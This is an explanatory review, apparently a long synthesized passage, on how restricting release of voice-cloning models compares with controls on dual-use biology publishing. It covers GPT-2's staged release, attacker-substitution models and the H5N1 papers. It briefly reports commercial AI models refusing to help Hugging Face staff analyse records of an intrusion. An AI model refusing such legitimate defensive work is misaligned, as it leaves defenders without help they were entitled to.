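# Release decisions for voice-cloning models and dual-use publication in biology: which controls reduced misuse

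## Voice cloning and dual-use research: background

Voice cloning is the use of a computer model to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. Dual-use research is scientific work meant to do good whose results someone could also use to do harm; in the life sciences, the term usually refers to work on dangerous microbes and toxins. The two fields share almost no techniques, but people in both must decide how much of their work to share with strangers, most of whom have good reasons for wanting it. A cloned voice can let a patient who is losing the ability to speak keep sounding like himself, but it can also help a fraudster pose as someone's daughter on the phone. Research on how a virus spreads can guide vaccine makers and perhaps also an attacker. Biologists and journal editors have argued over how much to publish since the early 2000s. Developers of speech models, which generate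 spoken audio, usually from text, faced the same decision more than a decade later.

### How a speech model copies a voice

Older speech systems needed hours of studio recordings from one speaker, and engineers built each voice separately. Current models need only a few seconds of recorded speech to copy a voice. The developer first trains a neural network on a very large collection of speech from thousands of people, most of it with transcripts. The network learns how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and pace.

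To clone a voice, a user supplies a short recording and some new text. An encoder converts the recording into numbers, either one list that summarises the speaker or a sequence of codes that each stand for a thin slice of sound. The model takes these numbers together with the text and predicts, slice by slice, how the same speaker would sound reading it. A decoder then turns the prediction into an audible waveform. (Designs vary, and some models predict the whole stretch of sound at once and refine it.)

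A voice-cloning model can copy a new voice from a sample without retraining, even if that voice was not in its training data. A developer therefore cannot protect people just by deleting their recordings from the training data. The user supplies the sample when using the model, so any check of whose voice it is and whether that person agreed has to happen then. The developer can make that check only if the request passes through the developer's own computers.

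### What a developer can release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options into six levels, from fully closed systems, through staged, hosted and programmatic access, to downloadable and fully open ones. For a speech model the practical choices look like this:

| What the developer releases | What a recipient can do | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
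| Demo recordings | Listen, and judge the quality | All use of the model |
| A hosted service, free or paid | Generate speech through a website or a programming interface | Who has an account, which requests succeed, what the logs keep |
| A paper | Learn the method, and rebuild the model with enough data, computing power and skill | The trained model, but no longer the method |
| Code | Skip much of the engineering; training still takes data and computing power | The trained model |
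| Weights | Run the model privately, retrain it, remove its safeguards | Future versions only |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file and the software to run it can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download. It is permanent because existing copies keep working and can be passed on even if the developer deletes the download page. The operator of a hosted service, by contrast, can close an account or shut the whole service down.

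Managed access is a middle course in which the developer gives the model only to applicants it has checked. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloadable models because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share the file, though it still creates a barrier. Keeping weights private also requires competent security. Stability AI first released its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted version in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

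Three controls come up often in debates about speech models. One is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, by capability or by group of users, while watching for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text model GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months.

A consent check is a step meant to confirm that a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. The weakest kind is self-attestation, where the user ticks a box claiming the right to clone the voice. A stronger kind has the speaker read a set sentence aloud so the service can compare the recording with the voice sample.

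A watermark is an inaudible signal that the developer's software adds to generated audio and that a matching detector can find. It does not stop anyone from making a recording. It helps only if someone runs the detector and the signal has survived any changes to the file.

Consent checks and watermarks are much easier to enforce on a hosted service than on a downloaded model, because someone who downloads the model can often delete the code for both.

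### From the anthrax letters to the editors' statement

The US government's working definition of dual-use research covers biological research with a "legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused to pose a biologic threat". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* takes this definition from a 2004 charter. Read loosely, it includes a great deal of microbiology. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) pointed out in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that a car and a kitchen knife are also dual-use. Officials use the term "dual use research of concern" (DURC) to try to separate out the narrow class of work that deserves special review.

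Dual-use research became a pressing issue in the United States in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill (Resnik 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, government statements soon pointed to a US-based microbiologist as the likely sender. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself before any trial.

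Congress responded to the anthrax letters in 2002 with two laws on who may possess, use and transfer a list of dangerous agents. The laws' focus on materials fits the case, because the accused was a trained insider with access to the bacterium, and the attack could be explained without reference to a journal article. But the letters also changed how politicians and the press read journal articles, and a few papers that might otherwise have interested only specialists caused public disputes.

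The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) gives the history of three of these papers. The first described an altered mouse virus with an unexpected effect in vaccinated animals. The Australian researchers discussed with colleagues whether to submit it. The *Journal of Virology* received it in July 2000 and published it in February 2001, months before the anthrax letters. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and when others later objected, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it. The second paper, published in *Science* in 2002, reported the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a House resolution criticising its publication, but the resolution did not pass. The third, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared a protein from the smallpox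 virus with its counterpart in the virus used as a vaccine.

The National Research Council committee broadly supported publishing all three papers. It argued that the methods behind the first two were already in the literature, so withholding those papers would have denied an attacker little, and that publication had alerted people working on defences. It also noted that the Australian team could have submitted its paper to an Australian or European journal, beyond the reach of any American rule. These conclusions are the considered judgement of well-informed people, who had no way to observe or measure what a hostile reader had learned.

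A group of journal editors released a joint statement before the committee reported. They met separately with scientists and officials after a one-day workshop at the National Academy of Sciences on 9 January 2003, and released the statement on 15 February at a scientific meeting in Denver. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* described the signatories as 32 journal editors. The list at the end of the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) includes the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, but also government officials, a representative of the American Library Association, and one author from each of two disputed papers, Eckard Wimmer (poliovirus) and Ariella Rosengard (smallpox).

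The signatories agreed on four points. Journals must publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. Editors will take security concerns seriously. Journals should design a process for reviewing papers that raise such concerns. If an editor concludes that a paper's likely harm outweighs its benefit, it "should be modified, or not be published". The first and last points conflict whenever the dangerous detail is the one another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment, and the signatories offered no rule for resolving that conflict. They believed that some information was too risky to publish, but conceded that "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They also set up no means of enforcement and no common record of how often editors changed or rejected papers on security grounds. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some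 observers saw the exercise as an attempt to pre-empt heavier government regulation.

### The Fink report and the NSABB

The committee's report is usually known as the Fink report, after its chair, the MIT biologist Gerald Fink, who had also signed the editors' statement. It supplied the list that the editors had not. The National Academies committee named seven classes of experiment that call for review before anyone carries them out, or at least before anyone publishes them in full. They are experiments that would:

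1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a microbe resistance to useful drugs;
3. make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful;
4. help it to spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts it can infect;
6. help it to escape diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted most of the checking to happen early, because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may have already described the work at conferences and to colleagues. Local biosafety committees, about 400 of which were already registered with the National Institutes of Health, would review proposals first and refer the hard cases to a national committee. For the publication stage, the committee recommended that scientists and journals govern themselves voluntarily. It declined to endorse a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology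 because it thought the chilling effect on biodefence research was a greater danger than the occasional publication of something harmful. It also acknowledged that American oversight would offer little protection unless other countries adopted it too.

The committee also proposed an advisory board, and the government acted quickly. On 4 March 2004 the US health department announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members drawn from science, security, law and publishing (HHS, 2004). The board advises federal agencies but cannot forbid an experiment or a paper. It first met in mid-2005. As Imperiale and Casadevall recount, it wrote a definition of DURC and adapted the seven classes. Its hardest case came in 2011, over two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

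Fink's list has outlasted the policies built on it. In July 2026, the government replaced its 2024 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) withdraws federal money from research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, most of them recognisably from Fink's list, if serious harm to society could follow. Its provisions on publishing research are as weak as the old report's, since journals only "should consider" setting up review procedures. The board appears dormant, as NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024.

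### Where the comparison is uneven

A biology paper provides knowledge, but a reader who wants to do harm with it also needs training, equipment and the right materials, and may still fail. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology made a similar point about AI-generated biological designs, which she said are hypotheses on a computer until somebody makes them in a laboratory. A trained speech model, by contrast, is already a working tool, and its user needs a recording of the victim and something for the voice to say.

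How closely the two fields compare depends on what is released. A speech paper published without model weights is fairly similar to a biology paper, because readers must still rebuild what it describes. The closest biological counterpart to the weights is a culture of the organism itself, and American law has controlled cultures of listed agents since 2002.

The harms also differ in size and frequency. A single biological attack could kill very many people, but such attacks are rare. Voice fraud is frequent, and each case does far less damage. This makes it harder to detect whether a control works in biology. Suppose, for illustration, that without any control one attack drawing on published research would occur every 50 years on average. If attacks arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is e^(−20/50), or about 67%. A control that halved the rate would raise that chance to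 about 82%. Twenty years without an attack are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the control halves the rate as if it does nothing, which is very weak evidence that it works. An effect on voice fraud would be easier to detect. If a country had 1,000 cases a month and a control cut them to 900, the drop would be more than twice the size of ordinary chance variation within a single month. This comparison assumes that cases were counted properly and nothing else changed, and usually neither is true.

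### Four verdicts on a control

The first possible verdict is that misuse fell, meaning there was less of it than there would have been without the control. Misuse may still be higher than the year before, because fraud can rise as cloning gets cheaper even when a control prevents some of it. Showing that misuse fell in this sense requires counts of misuse from before and after the control, a similar group that never had it (such as another country or a rival service), and a check that the misuse did not move elsewhere.

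Displacement occurs when a control causes misuse or research to move to another tool, journal, laboratory or country. If a service tightens its consent check and then receives fewer complaints, this shows only that complaints about that service fell. To find evidence of displacement, researchers have to follow the same people, or the same kind of activity, across the places where they might go. Displacement can be partial, with some users moving and others giving up, so the net change matters. If research moves to a less careful laboratory, the world may be worse off even if the total amount of work shrinks.

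To find that a control had "no effect", a study must be sensitive enough to detect a worthwhile change and then find none. Demonstrating that testers can get round a control in two minutes is not enough, because it does not show how many real offenders would have bothered.

The fourth verdict, that nobody can tell whether the control reduced misuse, covers all remaining cases. It applies where nobody counted the misuse, there was nothing to compare it with, several things changed at once, or the event is so rare that its absence provides almost no evidence. Such a control may still be worth having, particularly against a catastrophe, but the case for it has to rest on reasoning about how attackers behave.

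## When restricting release should reduce misuse: theory

Two short papers supply much of the theory of how attackers get their tools and how they respond when denied access. One used voice cloning as its main example and drew remedies from biology laboratories and elsewhere. The other compared AI research with pathogens, door locks, nuclear engineering and software bugs. Neither measured misuse, but together they identify most of the quantities that researchers would need to measure.

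### From a demonstration to a working fraud

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes three ways in which research can help a wrongdoer. A product hazard is ready-made software that someone can use for harm, such as a free voice-cloning app, and it mostly helps people with little skill or only a weak motive. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people with some technical ability but no research team. An attention hazard is the idea itself, as when a scammer first reads that cloning a voice is possible. The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice fraud limits the attention hazard, but telephone companies may need the publicity before they will spend money on making caller numbers harder to fake.

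Several things have to happen before any of these hazards becomes a crime. The scammer has to know about voice cloning and may have to persuade a boss that it is worth the cost. To deploy it, the scammer then has to find someone with the skills, rebuild the system from what its authors published, and remove any consent check or watermark. Deployment is easier if the tool fits into an existing business, as it does with phone scams, and if callers can already fake the number that appears on the victim's screen. The scammer will keep using the clone only if it earns more than it costs and the scammer can tell that it does.

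Withholding a model makes deployment harder. It does nothing about awareness once a demonstration is public, and it leaves the faked caller number alone.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call movement along this path an access ratchet, because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo. They used the idea to warn against being reassured by a lack of misuse so far. Face2Face, a system that changes a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, so the lack of misuse was weak evidence that such a product would be safe. Voice cloning has since moved a long way along the path. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a voice-cloning model that anyone can download, and leaves watermarks and consent checks for later users to add.

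For developers who want to slow the one-way spread of a capability, Ovadya and Whittlestone listed options for what to release, when, and to whom. A developer can release anything from a finished program to a bare description of the concept. It can set a release date, reassess the risk every couple of months, widen access in stages, or wait for an event such as another team publishing the same technique. It can approve requests one by one, share with an informal circle of trusted research groups, or accept people whom an auditor has cleared for a given level of risk.

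That last option borrows from biosafety, which sorts microbes into risk groups and sets stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous microbes. The comparison is a little odd because biosafety rules cover how a laboratory handles a microbe, not what its scientists may publish. Ovadya and Whittlestone also acknowledged that they had not checked whether the practices they listed, from biosafety, computer security and ethics review boards, are widely followed or do more good than harm.

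They also acknowledged obstacles. Two harmless papers can combine into a harmful method, and a field can advance in steps too small for anyone to call dangerous. The most awkward obstacle is the defector problem, where most laboratories agree to withhold something and one gains an advantage by breaking the agreement. Even so, they thought release practices could reduce harm substantially by slowing the spread of misuse.

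### What publication adds for a given attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than it helps defenders. They set aside every other benefit of open science, so their answer is only one factor in a release decision.

Shevlane and Dafoe first considered counterfactual possession, the chance that a would-be attacker gets the knowledge or tool even if the author withholds it. The attacker might discover it independently or get it from other attackers. They then considered the attacker's capacity to absorb and apply what the author publishes. They also asked whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard or expensive it would be to spread.

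Publishing a technical paper matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. One way to write this is a × (1 − p), where a is the chance that an attacker can apply the knowledge and p is the chance of getting it without the paper. With invented numbers, a novice who can rarely apply the knowledge (a = 0.05, p = 0) scores 0.05, a competent engineer (a = 0.6, p = 0.1) scores 0.54, and a state laboratory that could probably get the knowledge anyway (a = 0.95, p = 0.9) scores about 0.1.

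Who benefits from a release depends on what is released. A new scientific insight helps strong teams that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones could write their own from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

| Factor | Paper on making a virus more dangerous | Speech model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Low for most groups if the insight is new; higher for a state programme | Low for the first model of its kind; high once similar weights are online |
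| Capacity to apply it | Takes trained people, a laboratory and the right materials | Takes a computer, a short recording and a script |
| Available defences | A vaccine or drug for some viruses, nothing adequate for others | Detectors, calling back on a known number, other proofs of identity |
| Cost of spreading a defence | Development, manufacture and delivery to large populations | New habits for banks, firms and families, perhaps scanning of calls |
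| Who gains most | Skilled groups just short of the discovery | People with little skill or money |

Voice cloning and biology differ most in attackers' ability to apply the knowledge. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a system that imitates a speaker from a three-second sample, and notes that the system's remaining flaws hinder trivial misuse but should not be relied on. An editor who removes a method from a virus paper may stop a fairly skilled group, while a developer who withholds weights mostly stops people who could never have built the model. Restriction should therefore stop a larger share of attackers in speech than in biology, at least until somebody else publishes a substitute.

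The line between knowledge and tools is also less clear in the life sciences than the table suggests. Evans's *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) describes how drug researchers told their software to look for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones. In under six hours it generated 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX, though somebody would still have to make the chemicals. Evans argues that oversight built around lists of known pathogens misses threats of this kind, and a theory about whether to publish only helps authors who think to apply it.

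Publication is also more useful as a warning in biology than in voice cloning. Vaccine makers may learn of a weakness they had missed from a paper on one virus, and of another from the next paper. Voice cloning has one obvious danger, which is that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a warning is redundant when defenders already know the only obvious misuse, so releasing a tenth open speech model would not alert them to anything new.

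Defences are hard to spread in both voice cloning and biology, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe objected to borrowing rules from computer security. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. They contrasted this with a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the useful and very old habit of recognising people by their voices. A closer parallel was a 2003 paper showing how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, where the only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, but they reasoned from examples and did not estimate the fraction.

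### GPT-2 and the case for openness

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started much of this argument. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. OpenAI published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access to study misuse, detection and bias, and watched online forums for signs of abuse.

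Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it other than publicity.

Others set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, had rebuilt the largest version before OpenAI released it, at a computing cost of about $50,000. They argued that releasing their copy was a reasonable step towards countering abuse, because so many people could build one and such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text.

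Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* made a similar case for publishing the company's own model, which was slightly larger than GPT-2. The post argued that, as in information security, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can guard against malicious uses. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the post to Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist. They say he first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous, and later argued that the dangers were real and were a reason for openness.

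The Brown replication is good evidence that a capable university group could copy GPT-2, but weaker evidence that restriction is futile, because the students benefited from other people's openness. They adapted published code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and reused many of its settings, while Google supplied the computing. A spammer in 2019 would also have had Grover's code, but might not have had a university's support or free computing. The replication would have been harder if Grover's developers had been as guarded as OpenAI.

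The claim about detection is partly right. OpenAI trained a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, and found that detectors became more accurate when trained on larger models' output. It did not consider 95% good enough for a detector used alone, and it acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it. But defenders do not always need the weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples from all four versions of the model, which let outsiders work on detection while OpenAI still withheld the two largest versions.

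Defenders sometimes need the model itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a single incident from computer security, but it shows a restriction hindering defenders. A bank testing its phone system against cloned voices could meet the same problem if a speech service blocked its tests as impersonation.

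### What a delay can buy

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim in delaying GPT-2's release as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

OpenAI's monitoring gives some idea of whom the delay affected. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into low-skilled individuals, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored teams. They found no direct misuse, but did find some discussion of it on public forums, by people who seemed to understand little of the technology. Interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the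 discussion, which would make it an attention hazard created partly by the decision to withhold. They expected staged release to affect mainly the low-skilled and moderately skilled groups, and acknowledged that they could not see what states were doing.

OpenAI's delayed release of the large GPT-2 model provides very little evidence about whether delay reduces misuse. OpenAI found almost no misuse while it withheld the model, but it had no comparable model, released immediately, to compare it with. Low interest among criminals would explain that finding just as well as the delay would.

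Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release. Clark thought that forecasters of AI risk had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. Willison reports that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by 2024. A nine-month delay is of little use if the misuse is several years away and nobody uses the time to build defences.

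Commey's model quantifies how much a delay affects different groups. It assumes that members of a group shut out of a restricted model find substitutes at a constant rate λ per year. Publication then adds a fraction e^(−λt) of the restricted model's full usefulness to that group's expected capability at time t, since some members would have found a substitute by then anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication adds about 39% of full usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For opportunists who have almost no way to find a substitute, λ is near zero and publication adds nearly the full usefulness.

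Whether restricting release reduces misuse depends partly on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. If sophisticated attackers find them faster than defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage. It can still be the better policy if it keeps enough opportunists from gaining access.

Commey also calculated the chance that an early-access period gives defenders a real head start, meaning that they deploy a protection before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. With a deployment rate μ and a period of τ years, the chance is:

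μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start for defenders then succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it permanent barely raises that figure, because the attackers usually finish first. Voice cloning looks closer to this case than to one that a software patch can fix, since defending against it requires banks and families to change how they check who is calling.

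*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of early access to AI systems that can find software flaws, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, raising attackers' and defenders' abilities equally made attacks more intense and didn't benefit defenders. Defenders gained only when their abilities rose relative to the attackers'.

Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Commey notes that these percentages are not the probability that each policy is right, and they change with the range of assumptions. With a wider range, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights. More usefully, the comparison shows how the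 case for controlled access varies with opportunistic misuse, meaning harm done by attackers who could not act without easy public release. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations where such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. Commey lists this harm among six quantities that have not been measured.

Releasing weights with safeguards does well in the model because a safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop a casual user. For speech, a safeguarded release would mean publishing the weights with the watermark on by default. In the baseline, Commey also assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

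### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a finding is less worrying when attackers are able to discover it themselves. They do not accept, however, that a researcher can justify publishing because another team will soon publish the same thing or because most of it is already in the literature. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

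The rule addresses a coordination problem. If ten laboratories can build a tool and each expects the other nine to release it, all ten may release it, and their predictions will have been correct. Withholding the tool might have worked if all ten had done it, but no laboratory had a reason of its own to go first.

The effect of one laboratory's restraint depends on how many others could release the same tool and how they behave. Suppose there are ten laboratories, and nine of them each independently hold back with a probability of 90%. If the tenth also holds back rather than releasing the tool, the chance that nobody releases it rises from zero to 0.9^9, or about 39%. With 49 other laboratories instead of nine, it rises to only 0.6%. One laboratory's restraint is therefore most useful in a small field whose members can talk to one another, and achieves little in a large field unless the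 others are also bound to hold back.

A group at Brown University built a copy of GPT-2 and published it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussions with researchers. He reasoned in his *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone computing time on the way to a better one. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would produce something similar.

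Restricting release is harder to defend when the material is already public, because withholding a duplicate denies an attacker very little. A norm against release may influence what other people publish in the future, but it can't undo past publication. The Fink committee defended two of the disputed virus papers it considered on this ground. A speech developer today can make much the same argument for releasing a model no better than one already available for download.

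Risk assessors call this marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also disagree on the baseline; some compare a model with an earlier state of the world, others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

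The choice of baseline matters because small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the concern. If each of 20 releases added 5% to the risk left by the last, each might pass a test of marginal risk, yet total risk would grow to about 2.7 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open-weight release with the one before as a "slippery slope", since nobody can withdraw the earlier weights.

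OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019. Readers gave the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, and the small difference made the company more inclined to release the largest model.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both how much the release would add to what is already available and how capable the best models already are. The argument that "someone else will publish it" addresses only the first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and rival open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little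 by a marginal test. But the best models on that test, some of them open-weight, were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

### How displacement cancels a control

Controls applied after release can also fail when people turned away by one service go to another. *Alania-2* (2026), for example, describes a Turkish voice-cloning service whose developers keep the weights private and require every user to declare that they have the speaker's consent. A fraudster unwilling to make that declaration could instead download an open model, if one produces good enough Turkish speech.

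A simple model, offered here as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how much this matters:

net reduction in misuse = m × b × (1 − d × e)

Here m is the share of all misuse that uses the restricted tools, and b is the share of that misuse the control blocks. A share d of the people blocked switch to another tool and do e times as much harm with it as before.

| Case | m | b | d | e | Net reduction |
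|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most switch to a good substitute | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 6% |
| Few switch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Most switch to a poor substitute | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22% |
| The control blocks everyone; most switch | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 7% |
| The control covers most of the market; most switch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10% |

In both of the first two cases, operators of the restricted services see misuse on their own systems fall by 80%, but the reduction across all tools is nearly five times larger in the second case. Even a perfect control adds little if nearly everyone can switch to another tool, so a developer who spends a year raising b from 0.8 to 1.0 may reduce total misuse by only about one more percentage point.

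Restricting release can even increase misuse if people who move to an open model escape the limits and logs of a hosted service and do more harm than before. With e at 1.2 and d at 0.9, total misuse rises by about 3%.

The quantities also affect one another. When one service tightens its checks, its users have many alternatives. If all the large services tighten theirs together, m rises and d probably falls, because the remaining options take more skill to find and run. Good open weights that anyone can install push d and e back up. The model holds the number of attackers fixed, so it leaves out newcomers whom publicity or a cheaper tool might attract.

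The percentage reduction in misuse is a sensible measure for voice fraud, but in biology even one determined group that finds another route may matter more than all the groups that gave up. Biosecurity specialists therefore look for a chokepoint, a step that most attackers must take and that a small number of organisations control, such as the purchase of synthetic DNA.

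## Biology papers reviewed before publication: case histories

Journal editors have seldom kept back sensitive biology research, although they seem well placed to do so because most biologists want to publish in journals and a few editors decide what gets in. Elisa Harris (2016), an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that the US government had asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts in more than ten years. Over the same period, she said, journal editors were known to have rejected two others because they and the authors could not agree on removing sensitive information.

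One of the rejected papers dealt with smallpox and diagnostic tests, and its author published it in another journal. Harris did not say whether that journal removed any of the disputed detail, so the first journal's refusal may have protected little or nothing. The other rejected paper modelled anthrax attacks. Harris mentioned no later publication, so it may be the only manuscript in her count that security objections kept out of print permanently.

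Harris attached a list from the National Institutes of Health of the six manuscripts that went to the board:

| Manuscript | Reached the board | Board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers on the 1918 influenza virus | September 2005 | Publish, with more on the benefits | *Science* and *Nature* published them |
| Genetic diversity of the smallpox virus | November 2005 | Publish, with added context | *Science* published it |
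| An anthrax vaccine tested in guinea pigs | November 2011 | Correct the science first | *Vaccine* published it |
| Two papers on H5N1 bird flu | November 2011 | Withhold key details; reversed in March 2012 | *Nature* and *Science* published revised versions |

All six papers were published. The board thought the anthrax vaccine paper would probably raise little concern once its authors had fixed the scientific faults. It also worried that the press would sensationalise the findings, a concern more about public alarm than about attackers.

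### The 1918 influenza papers

The board received its first two manuscripts only a few months after it began meeting. One described a reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and the other described some of the virus's genes. The board advised the journals to publish both. It asked the authors to say more about the public health benefits, proposed an editorial to accompany the papers, and told the government to look at the safety rules for laboratories handling 1918 viruses. Both papers came out that autumn with nothing withheld, so the review delayed them by weeks at most.

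Adding a paragraph about public health may reassure politicians, but it does not make a paper harder to misuse. The only advice that addressed physical danger concerned laboratory safety, and it was directed to the government. Publishing the genome was also irreversible, like releasing a model's weights. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still treats the publication as a landmark example of how open genetic data can create dual-use concerns.

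The same pattern held for years afterwards. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) wrote in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that editors had almost always published worrying virus papers in full. The editors usually asked for more information about safety precautions and often added an editorial on the work's scientific value. Both men had served on the NSABB for its first nine years.

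### H5N1: from redaction to publication

In 2011, the H5N1 flu virus was devastating bird populations and occasionally infecting people, probably through direct contact with sick birds. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Each team had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt this way.

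The editors no longer fully controlled the release of the details, because Fouchier had already announced his result at an influenza conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press coverage that followed prompted objections to both the experiment and its publication.

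The danger of the virus depended partly on its death rate, which was disputed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives the official count as of January 2012 as 577 confirmed human cases, 340 of them (59%) fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high because it counted only people sick enough to reach hospital. Another group estimated that 1–2% of people exposed to the virus had been infected, which would imply many mild cases and a much lower death rate. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who sat on the board, and a colleague replied that surveys of antibodies in the blood supported a death rate of between 30% and 80%. Even a 30% death rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread like ordinary flu, but nobody knew whether a version that spread easily would stay as deadly.

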